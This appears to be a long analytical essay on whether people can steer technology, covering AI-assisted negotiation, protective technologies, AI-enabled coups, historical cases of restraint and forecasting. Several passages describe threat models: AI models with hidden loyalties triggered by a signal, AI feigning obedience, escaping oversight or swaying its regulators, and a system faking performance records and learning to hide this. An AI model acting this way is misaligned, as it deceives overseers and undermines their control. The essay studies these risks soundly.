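*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) explores the possibility that AI could give people more control over the future than they have ever had. The essay shares some of the concerns of the gradual disempowerment paper that Douglas later co-wrote with Kulveit, and it accepts that arms races and markets often lead to results that nobody chose. People eradicated smallpox, but they have no comparable way to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years.

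Cotton-Barratt and Douglas identify three obstacles to steering the future. People understand too little about the long-term effects of what they do, they mostly care about the near future, and they find it hard to cooperate. These are all matters of degree, so they could shrink. The "choice transition" would occur if somebody became good enough at deliberate, far-sighted steering to decide which new forces were allowed to shape the world.

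AI could improve people's understanding through better forecasts and help them cooperate by making negotiation faster. A hundred governments form 4,950 pairs. One team of diplomats spending a week on each pair would need about 95 years. AI representatives could hold all the talks at once and bring draft agreements back for the governments to accept or reject.

AI could also help parties make agreements without revealing their secrets to each other. Suppose each of two companies would slow down if it knew the other was close to building a dangerous system, but neither will reveal its progress. They could let two AI agents read both companies' files, agree on terms and report only those. The companies would then delete the agents so that the secrets would not leak. AI inspectors could later check compliance in the same way, and the companies could jointly authorise an AI system to enforce the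 deal.

The same technology could also make steering harder. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that a company can now afford to pursue its owners' values at some cost to its profits, partly because its competitors cannot grow quickly and are run by people with consciences. AI-run competitors might lack both limits. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas tend to think that the AI systems running these companies would still act on behalf of somebody who could see the wider problem and make agreements to solve it. They accept that this might not happen if too many systems escaped oversight.

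A reader of the essay doubted that anybody could make deliberate steering permanent, since they would have to control every kind of competition forever. That includes competition among ideas in their own decision-making, because even learning involves trying things and keeping what works. But the essay requires only that people understand and accept new forces before those forces become influential.

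It is harder to say who would control the direction of technology. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list a democratic world republic, an immortal dictator and a coalition of AI systems among the possibilities, and they expect the transition to be practically irreversible. The transition could therefore end most people's control instead of extending it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a liberal democracy with well-informed voters could also pass through the transition, and it could keep the ability to change its mind.

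This route would preserve control only if AI systems forecast honestly even when their users or developers disliked the result. Rival governments would also have to be able to trust the systems that negotiated for them. Otherwise, governments might refuse to use the systems, or accept agreements that served the systems' developers. A system that represented a hundred governments at once would be well placed to manipulate all of them.

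### Building protective technologies first

People can gain some control by choosing which technologies to develop first, even if they don't agree on a long-term future. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors later stressed that governments and funders should consider technologies together, because one can make another safer, defend against it or replace it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours technologies that help people defend themselves without giving a central authority more power.

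In cybersecurity, for example, Drago points out that nobody has to invent tools for attack before tools for defence. Suppose an AI system can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, and the software's maintainers can repair ten a day. If attackers get the system on the same day as the maintainers, they can choose among all 1,000 flaws. If the maintainers get it 90 days earlier, only 100 flaws are left. If the government had already funded tools that could repair 50 flaws a day, a 20-day head start would be enough to repair them all.

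The maintainers only need to have their defences ready first, which is much easier than stopping the attackers' technology forever. They could therefore succeed even if, as Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize would argue, people cannot hold back a technology that offers a decisive advantage. Drago also thinks people can make an alternative competitive by supporting it early, as governments did with renewable energy.

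This can work because many technologies become cheaper as producers gain experience. Suppose a new technology costs five times as much as an established one, and its cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles. After eight doublings, when total production is 256 times its starting level, the new technology is cheaper than the established one. Somebody has to cover the extra cost until then, and for longer if the established technology is also getting cheaper.

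Drago wants people to give this early support to AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. He suggests models trained to serve one person, cheap models that people can run on their own computers, and powerful systems for narrow tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that millions of individual customers could help developers improve such products faster than a few large companies could. But he warns that the opportunity may not last, because people who lose their jobs to automation will not have the money to buy these products. He accepts that the whole plan is speculative.

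Differential development requires people to recognise in advance which technologies will protect them, and to advance those more than the dangerous ones. General-purpose AI models make this difficult. A model that becomes better at understanding software may become better at both repairing and attacking it. Who gets to use the model first and what other defences are ready then matter more than which model people build. Narrow systems are easier to develop separately, but they help only if they can compete with general ones.

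### Control in a few hands

Some people might keep control over technology by taking control away from everyone else. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group or even one person could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could occur even in an established democracy.

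The danger comes partly from AI replacing staff. As Davidson and colleagues point out, even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can delay an order or tell a journalist about it. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had most of the chain of command on their side, but members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

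A leader who needs 50,000 soldiers to hold a capital city has to recruit many who have friends and relatives among the protesters. A leader who needs only 50 people to supervise armed drones can choose the 50 most loyal. Even if the law gives both leaders the same powers, the second has far less reason to fear that people will refuse orders. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas add that AI could let a small group manage a large organisation in detail without relying on deputies they cannot fully trust.

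Leaders could make AI staff openly loyal to themselves. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company might train a model to serve him, then sell it to the army and several ministries. If the model behaved normally until he sent it a signal, ordinary tests might not reveal its loyalty to him. Finally, a few people might have sole access to a system that could plan a coup better than anyone else could plan to stop it.

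Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of an army's AI systems, an executive at one of them could corrupt only that quarter.

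AI staff could also restore the missing check if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. They might do this more consistently than soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. But somebody has to decide which orders are illegal, and the leader the rule is meant to restrain must not be able to retrain the systems. This training also conflicts with the goal of building AI systems that always accept correction, because a system that refuses illegal orders has to tell a legitimate correction from one that is part of a coup.

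Fear of a coup could help someone concentrate power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders might respond to this fear by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that their side would be the one to seize power if anyone did. The reply was that only one person or small group can win such a contest, so almost anyone who tries should expect to lose. This gives most powerful people a reason to prefer shared safeguards, though perhaps not those who think they are ahead.

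A small group could keep control in this way only if its AI systems really obeyed it. If the systems were only pretending to obey, the plotters would remove every human check on them and then lose power themselves.

Policies meant to reduce other dangers from AI could also concentrate control. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI from most people, partly because this would increase the power of the companies that still had it. They want AI to be widely available, though they accept that this could be dangerous if superintelligent systems proved possible. If a government allowed only three companies to train the most powerful systems, inspectors would have fewer models to check for secret loyalties, but a would-be dictator would not need to win over as many companies.

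## How far people have steered technology in the past

Determinists and their critics disagree about what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Nobody can rerun history to find out, but some events come close. Inventors have worked independently on the same problem, wars and oceans have separated whole societies, and governments have promoted some technologies and suppressed others.

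### How often inventors coincide

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed (Kelly, 2010, *What Technology Wants*). The sociologist Robert Merton collected 261 such cases in 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he also noticed that writers had repeatedly discovered this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

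Such lists show that coincidences happen but not how common they are, because they leave out the ideas that only one person had. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies that count both kinds of idea. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, and 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the respondents were halfway through their projects on average, somebody else would get to the result first in about 2.5% of projects. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where teams submit each protein model to a shared databank before publication, so the records reveal rival teams. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins.

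Patents suggest a far lower rate of simultaneous invention. The US patent office used to hold a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ina Ganguli and colleagues counted 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, while inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. Even if the applicants in every decision had invented the same thing independently, the decisions would equal only about 0.02% of successful applications.

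Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer had dropped it. If somebody else has a 2.5% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 60% chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. But ideas that look important attract more researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, there is only a 12% chance that it will stay unknown for 20 years. Clancy concludes that the major developments in science and technology are robust, but the smaller ones are not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody recognises in advance.

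Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, quote Merton's view that scientific discoveries are usually made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. Clancy's figures suggest that this is not true of ordinary ideas, though Merton may be right about major ones.

### What happens when communities separate

Even a high rate of coincidence among inventors from one community would be weak evidence about alternative paths. Suppose a problem has ten workable solutions. Two inventors with no common background, each choosing at random, would agree one time in ten. Two who had read the same article recommending one approach might agree nine times in ten. Their agreement would show that the article was influential, but not that the other nine solutions were worse. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany worked independently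 and both ran jet engines in 1937, but they had learned much the same physics, and both their countries wanted faster aircraft.

Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied what happened when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. They translated the titles of scientific papers into English and compared each one with its five closest matches on each side. Before the war, an American paper resembled its closest German matches about as much as its closest American ones. During the war, the similarity between papers from opposing sides fell every year. Some of this decline may have come from the two sides having different wartime problems to solve, rather than from lost contact. But if science followed a single path,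 their papers should have diverged less.

The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for longer. Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school of mathematics in Moscow, and American mathematicians did much less work in its specialities than you would expect from their numbers. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got Soviet help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Yet Clancy sees no clear sign that the arrival of Soviet results transformed American mathematics. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the United States, or mathematicians on both sides had found them independently.

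In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that a technology's history has a strong but limited effect on its future. Inventors largely combine existing things, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A hundred components make 161,700 sets of three. Whatever people happen to try first tends to attract more effort. But perhaps only a few combinations are useful, and researchers can reach the same law of nature by many routes. Clancy expects policy to strongly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but thinks the major paradigms would probably appear eventually.

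Before they had any contact with Europe, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation and professional armies, used the concept of zero, wove dyed cotton and laid out cities in grids around central plazas. Barnett and colleagues add that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia and on bark paper in Mesoamerica. Large farming societies seem to converge on some solutions. But gunpowder and the magnetic compass apparently originated only in China, so other societies did without them until they learned of them through trade or war.

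It is harder to tell why Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use carts. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a history textbook, points out that the region had no large animals such as horses or oxen to pull carts, so the reason may have been their surroundings rather than a choice.

In *No True Scotland*, part of a series on surprising differences between societies' technologies, Matthijs Maas objects to dismissing such cases as premodern. He finds that none of the several definitions of a "technological civilisation" he considers justifies excluding them. If a civilisation is any society that had writing, armies and stone monuments, then it is circular to say that civilisations converge on those things. Another definition counts only societies that prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution. But historians disagree about whether coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement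 mattered most, so they would disagree about which societies to include.

Maas is right that determinists should not exclude inconvenient evidence, but variety among isolated societies mainly shows that several technologies could work. A determinist who stresses competition, as Allan Dafoe does, would expect some of that variety to disappear once the societies met.

### Trends that look automatic

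Determinists also point to trends that continue for decades whoever is in charge, such as Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers roughly kept to that pace for decades, through recessions and changes of market leader. But they knew about the prediction and used it in their planning. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps so that suppliers would know what equipment the industry would need and when. Moore's law was therefore partly a shared target, and firms had to spend heavily to meet it.

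People can also change the speed of a trend that looks smooth. Korzekwa (2023), in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, notes that costs normally fall as total production grows. If costs fall 20% each time total production doubles, they halve after about three doublings. An industry that doubles its total production every two years would then halve its costs in about six years, while one that doubles it every six years would take almost 19. Either trend would look automatic on a graph, even if a government had paid for the production that drove it.

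This is roughly what governments did with solar power. Germany, for example, passed a law in 2000 guaranteeing owners of new solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), electricity from new large solar plants cost 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and onshore wind cost 3.4 cents. Ninety-one percent of the large renewable projects that opened that year were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. SolarQuarter (2026), citing the report's next edition, says that solar costs had fallen by 89% since 2010 and onshore wind costs by 71%, largely because manufacturing expanded, particularly in China.

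Subsidies probably brought cheap solar power forward by many years, because few households would have bought panels at the early prices. But the price figures do not prove that subsidies caused the fall. Solar panels already powered satellites and remote equipment, and they might have become cheap eventually without help.

Korzekwa says the cost of nuclear power, by contrast, fell with experience only until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to make plants more expensive. Engineers then built fewer plants and ran fewer small experiments, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. He estimates that safety oversight raised construction costs in the United States tenfold, although poor project management also contributed. The two cases are good evidence that people can influence the direction of technology, because people helped one low-carbon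 source of electricity become cheaper and kept another from doing so.

### How much competition speeds adoption

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* provides the best measurement of competition's effect. It covers twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The main analysis uses more than 80,000 observations, each of which is the growth in one technology's use per person in one country in one year.

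Milner and Solstad measured how concentrated power was among the world's countries, using each country's share of population, military strength, steel production and energy use. They reason that disputes are more likely when power is spread evenly, which gives leaders more to fear from falling behind and more reason to overrule domestic industries that oppose a new technology.

Use per person grew by 4.26% a year at the average level of concentration. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, use grew by 5.6% a year, or about 31% faster. At that rate, use doubles in about 12 years instead of about 16. The same estimate implies growth of about 2.9% a year when concentration was one standard deviation higher, so technologies still spread when competition was weak.

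This supports Dafoe's view that competition matters, but the evidence is less extensive than it looks. Concentration has a single value each year for all countries, so the 80,000 observations contain fewer than 200 values of it. Concentration also moved slowly and peaked after major wars, when trade and politics were changing too. The researchers controlled for war and type of government, but they could not rule out every other explanation. They studied how quickly countries adopted existing technologies, not which technologies inventors developed.

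### Technologies that people held back

The estimates for nuclear power and geoengineering in the table below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Geoengineering here means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Available substitutes | Who enforced restraint | How long it lasted | Violations |
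|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Deterrence and prestige | Protection by a nuclear ally; conventional forces | Governments, the superpowers and international inspectors | Non-proliferation treaty in force since 1970 | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year in some countries | Coal, gas and hydropower; later wind and solar | Voters, legislatures and regulators | Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, Germany in 2023 | No known secret plants, but Italy imports nuclear electricity from France |
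| Human reproductive cloning | Little in the short term | Fertility treatment, donors and adoption | National laws and the medical profession | Since the late 1990s | One group claimed a birth in 2002 but offered no proof |
| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing | Nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons | Governments, under a treaty with no inspectors | Treaty in force since 1975 | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
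| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Cutting emissions and adapting, which are slower | Climate scientists and campaigners | Since the first proposals in 1974 | A start-up has released small amounts of sulphur dioxide since 2022 |

Barnett and colleagues claim that people can easily restrain a technology only when it has close substitutes. Nuclear power fits this claim, but cloning fits it less well. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. This reply adds a second condition to their claim, because it implies that restraint can also work when the advantage arrives slowly.

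Some people propose nuclear weapons as the real test of whether people can steer technology, because nothing else is as powerful. Only nine countries have them. Maas estimates in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments pursued or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If nine of those led to today's arsenals, governments abandoned more than 70% of them. Some governments could do so because an ally promised to defend them, which partly substituted for having their own weapons. South Africa had no such ally, yet it dismantled six finished bombs. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology while they held most of the power. People failed to prevent nuclear weapons from existing, but they had considerable success in limiting which countries owned them.

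Substitutes also only partly explain why countries gave up biological weapons. The United States could renounce them in 1969 because it had nuclear weapons, but many countries without nuclear weapons also renounced biological ones. Some probably thought a disease would be too hard to control on a battlefield. The Soviet programme shows that a government can sign a treaty banning biological weapons and secretly develop them when nobody inspects its laboratories.

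Geoengineering is the clearest problem for the substitute theory, because no other method could cool the planet within months or a few years. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has used it on a large scale, since the costs of warming are still fairly low. He finds the lack of research more striking. Opponents say nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but they have also prevented the small experiments that might show this. *Efficacy of AI Activism* gives a rough guess of 30–60% for the influence of protests on the cancellation of one prominent experiment.

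Restraint on geoengineering research depended on a small group, and a few people could weaken it. Korzekwa reports that the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006.

Who would benefit may matter more. Most of the gains from a cooler planet would go to people other than whoever paid for the spraying. Korzekwa thinks the main reason to doubt that AI Impacts' cases show people resisting a strong temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. He gives the example of vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear how much Pfizer or Moderna would have earned from the extra month. The ethics boards that approve trials also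 had little reason to take the risk, because people would blame them for a volunteer's death but not for deaths caused by a delay.

Relaxing restrictions on a technology does not always bring an advantage. Heninger writes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did. Their vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the West's lead in medical research.

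The claim by Barnett and colleagues is therefore too narrow. Restraint is hardest to maintain when someone can quickly gain a large advantage by breaking it and keep most of the benefit. A good substitute reduces the temptation, but so can an alliance, credible inspections, or a benefit that everyone shares. AI that replaces workers could be very tempting because a company that used it would keep much of the savings.

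### Missing and mislabelled cases

These cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because they are not a random sample. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for successes, and found its examples by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature. Milner and Solstad's data have the opposite bias, because they cover only technologies that many countries had used widely and so omit inventions that nearly every country declined.

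History as a whole probably has the second bias. In the second century, builders near what is now Peshawar put up wooden towers more than 120 metres high. Lightning eventually burned them down so completely that, according to Maas, nobody really knows what they looked like. Technologies that people never finished are even easier to forget. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* quotes the historian Thomas Misa's warning that because we see only the results, we assume there was no other path.

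Suppose experts judged 100 technologies to be decisive, and people built 60 of them and abandoned 40. If records survive for 90% of the technologies people built but only 30% of the ones they abandoned, a historian will find 54 that people built and 12 that they abandoned. A historian who relied on these records would conclude that people built about 82% of decisive technologies, when the true figure is 60%.

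Historians may also call a technology decisive only after it has succeeded, which is the problem Drago found in the Mechanize essay. American engineers worked on nuclear-powered bombers for about fifteen years, and some officials feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, and few people now think of the bomber as a decisive technology that America gave up. If every air force had bought such bombers, a determinist might cite them as proof that nobody can resist a military advantage.

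Technologies can be delayed or abandoned without anyone trying to control their direction, so critics of determinism can overstate human control if they count every such case. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay mentions mechanical sawmills, which investors in England avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. It also mentions the flying shuttle, which weavers gained only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, seemingly because nobody had thought of it. History could easily have gone differently in both cases, but nobody was deliberately steering the technology. In other cases, engineers dropped an idea because it would not have worked, not out of restraint.

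### What people could steer

People have had the most influence over how fast technology develops. They can speed up a technology by paying for early production, as they did with solar power, and slow it by opposing construction or research. Few of these policies needed worldwide agreement. One rich country can create a market large enough to bring costs down, and a national regulator can stop construction at home as long as competitors do not gain too much.

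People have also influenced the order in which technologies develop. Cheap solar power could have arrived well after cheap nuclear power if governments had supported the two differently. Such support costs least before one technology becomes entrenched and hard to replace.

The use of a technology has been easier to restrict when outsiders could see violations and respond to them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because everyone would notice and the victim or its allies might retaliate. A secret biological weapons laboratory is much harder to detect than a nuclear attack.

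People have had the least control over whether a technology exists. Cloning has stayed off limits for about a generation, and nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, but most governments had little need for either. Once somebody has shown that a very useful technology works, people have usually managed to limit who owns it or how it is used instead. Heninger similarly thinks that regulation can prevent an innovation more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading.

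### Why AI may fall outside this record

AI lacks several features that made earlier restraint easier. Maas notes that people have more often abandoned technologies that took a long time to build, earned nothing along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each generation of their models while they work on the next. Korzekwa adds that inspectors might struggle to tell a data centre training a powerful AI model from one updating a search engine. He also points out that nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Regulators could therefore do as well with AI as they have with nuclear power and still fail.

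AI systems that do research could also make discoveries harder to hold back. Clancy estimates that an ordinary idea has a 60% chance of remaining unknown for 20 years after its discoverer drops it, but this depends on how many people are looking. If AI multiplied the number of independent researchers by ten, the chance of discovery would rise from 2.5% to about 22% a year, and the chance of the idea remaining unknown for 20 years would fall below 1%. But if the new researchers were all copies of one model, with the same blind spots, they might only explore a few lines of research very quickly.

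The largest difference from strategically capable AI is that earlier technologies took no part in decisions about them. When Italians voted on nuclear power in 1987, only companies, engineers and other people could campaign for it. Voters could see that these campaigners had a stake in the result, and improving reactor designs did not make the campaigners more persuasive.

An AI system, however, could summarise the evidence for the legislators who regulate it, draft their rules and help inspectors enforce them. If it did this honestly, people might understand the technology's effects sooner than in any of the earlier cases. If it favoured its developer or had aims of its own, it could influence the decisions meant to control it, and that influence could grow as its abilities improved.

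## Whether strategic skill gives power over events

People who expect AI systems to take control of the direction of technology assume that a better strategist gets more of what it wants. That is true in chess, where no human player can now compete with the best programs. It is less obvious in business or politics, where accidents and other people's decisions can ruin any plan. If the world is too unpredictable for planning to work, an AI system could be far better than people at strategy and still have little influence over technology.

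### The argument that long-term strategy gains little

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman divide work according to how soon anyone can judge it. An engineer can test a bridge design before building starts, but a company's board cannot be sure that a ten-year strategy was good until the ten years are over. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a much larger advantage over people in work that can be judged early, which they call short-term.

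Barak and Edelman give several reasons. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good results, and a long task offers few results to reward. If each step of a task has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system has a 60% chance of getting through ten steps but only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100, so it would seldom receive a reward to learn from. Sophisticated methods of prediction also help less for more distant events. Elaborate weather models are much better than rules of thumb for the next few days, but far enough ahead they do no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are much like the weather in this respect.

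They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors, so boards could presumably have hired cleverer people if raw intelligence were the key to running a company.

Barak and Edelman leave open the possibility that an AI system could plan for the long term, but argue that it would have to compete with people who have AI tools of their own. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the executive can understand and check. An AI chief executive might have a strategy as hard to explain as a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only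 by a vast tree of possible moves. The directors would have to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that they would.

### Replies to Barak and Edelman

The Swedish scores are the weakest part of the argument. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, pointed out that if a job requires anything besides intelligence, selecting for the other qualities lowers the average score. If a board has 1,000 candidates and only ten have the necessary experience and contacts, the cleverest of those ten will typically be at about the 91st percentile of the thousand, even though the board made its final choice on intelligence. The scores also come from people, so they are little evidence about the value of abilities that no person has.

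One such ability is reading far more than a person can. A critic estimated that the head of Amazon could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, already condensed by other people, whereas an AI system could work directly from the records of every sale. Barak and Edelman would give that work to short-term AI tools. The critic replied that the executive would then either rely on summaries and miss much of the detail, or leave most decisions to the tools and contribute little. Another commenter asked how easily an AI adviser might end up making the decisions, with the person playing only a minor part.

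A third reply is that even if AI has no advantage in long-term planning, it does not need one. An AI system could choose short, simple plans in areas where it was better than people, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking. Barak answered that defenders would have the same tools, so attackers and defenders would keep finding flaws much as they do now. Like Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, this works only if the defenders' tools do what the defenders want and are as good as the attackers'.

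Short-term systems might also become long-term ones during training. Suppose a developer rewards a system for code that performs well in its first hour, and the system learns to fake the performance records. If the developer discovers this months later and trains the system not to do it, the system might learn to be honest, or it might learn to look months ahead and avoid anything the developer would discover in that time.

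Some commenters instead thought people would keep an advantage because others might trust them more than AI systems. Given a choice between a person with AI advisers and an equally capable independent AI system, others might prefer to deal with the person. But the system could hire somebody to represent it, and the other parties might never know.

### How far chaos limits foresight

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this to an AI system with unlimited memory and computing power. The laws of physics would still prevent such an AI from making perfectly precise measurements. In some chaotic systems, uncertainty about the positions of atoms soon becomes uncertainty about things people can see, and no amount of intelligence can prevent this.

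Better information can delay the point at which a forecast fails, but not by much. If the error doubles every month, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by one month. Information ten times more precise extends it by about 3.3 months, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. Information a thousand times more precise adds about ten months, and a planner with data a million times more precise than its rivals' could forecast only about twenty months further ahead than they could.

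Some systems are less chaotic than this. Astronomers can predict that the Sun will last for several billion more years, and economies have grown for long periods despite many unpredictable events. If the error in a forecast doubles only once a year, information ten times more precise extends the forecast by 3.3 years.

Research on human forecasters suggests that skill can greatly extend how far ahead people can predict political events. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors doubled every 30 days, superforecasters would have needed information 256 times as precise to see those extra 240 days ahead. They mostly read the same news as everyone else, so errors in political forecasts probably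 grow much more slowly than that, at least on the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

A small lead in forecasting can also be enough to gain an advantage, even if it covers only the next few days. In June 1944, Allied meteorologists foresaw a brief break in the bad weather over the English Channel, while German forecasters expected the storms to continue. The Allies landed in Normandy during the break, when several German commanders were away from their posts.

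### Steering without long forecasts

An agent can control events it cannot predict far ahead if it keeps observing and correcting. Drivers, for example, respond to gusts of wind by turning the wheel when they notice the car drifting, without having to forecast each gust.

Suppose an agent wants to hold a rival's market share at some target, and any gap between the share and the target doubles every month. A gap of 1 unit would grow to 4,096 units in a year. To end the year within 2 units of the target, an agent that could act only at the start would have to make the initial gap 2,048 times smaller. If the agent could act every month and bring the gap back to 1 unit each time, the gap would never exceed 2 units, and the agent would need to predict only one month ahead.

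The agent would also need enough power to make the corrections. If the gap doubles each month and the agent can move the market share by only 1 unit a month, it can hold a gap of 1 unit, which grows to 2 and is brought back to 1. But a gap of 2 units grows to 4 and is brought back only to 3, and a month later it is 5. The agent has lost control because it noticed the gap after it had grown too large to correct. An AI system that spotted small changes early could therefore steer with much less power than a slower organisation would need, even if it could see no further ahead.

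A reply to Heninger and Johnson on LessWrong, under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues that an AI system asked to solve a problem could choose plans that do not depend on predicting anything unpredictable. One such plan is to prepare many options and wait. If an agent has 20 projects ready, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting an opening in a given year, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will, and the agent does not have to know which. Vaccines made from messenger RNA got such an opening when the covid pandemic suddenly gave governments a reason to pay for them, after researchers had worked on them for decades.

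Small advantages also add up when an agent makes many decisions. A strategist with a 55% chance of winning each contest has about an 84% chance of winning most of a series of 101. Chaos does not remove this advantage, because each contest can be short.

People can sometimes protect themselves against a better strategist by acting unpredictably. In a game where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match, a player who tosses the coin will win half the time against any opponent, however intelligent. But this works only in games where no choice is much better than another. A government that chose its research programmes by lot would escape manipulation, but it would also fund a lot of bad research.

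### AI forecasters against the best people

Forecasting is better measured than most of AI's strategic skills, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which gives major AI models a standard prompt and scores their answers to questions about the future. Professional forecasters were still ahead of the models. Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its community of users by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

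By July, AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on another test, a regularly updated set of questions called ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced this result. "Parity" means that the institute could not statistically distinguish the agents' accuracy from the forecasters', so a small gap in either direction may remain.

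On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants had to forecast, among other things, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they do not require people and AI systems to compete under equal conditions. A system that can update all its forecasts every day has an advantage over an equally perceptive person who has a job.

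Much of AI's strength comes from being able to do this much work. The same author says an AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Preseen's agent answered one question by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Developers can also have a system predict a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and run it again. They can't do this with a person who remembers the outcome. AI agents still make mistakes in reasoning about probability, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that people would notice.

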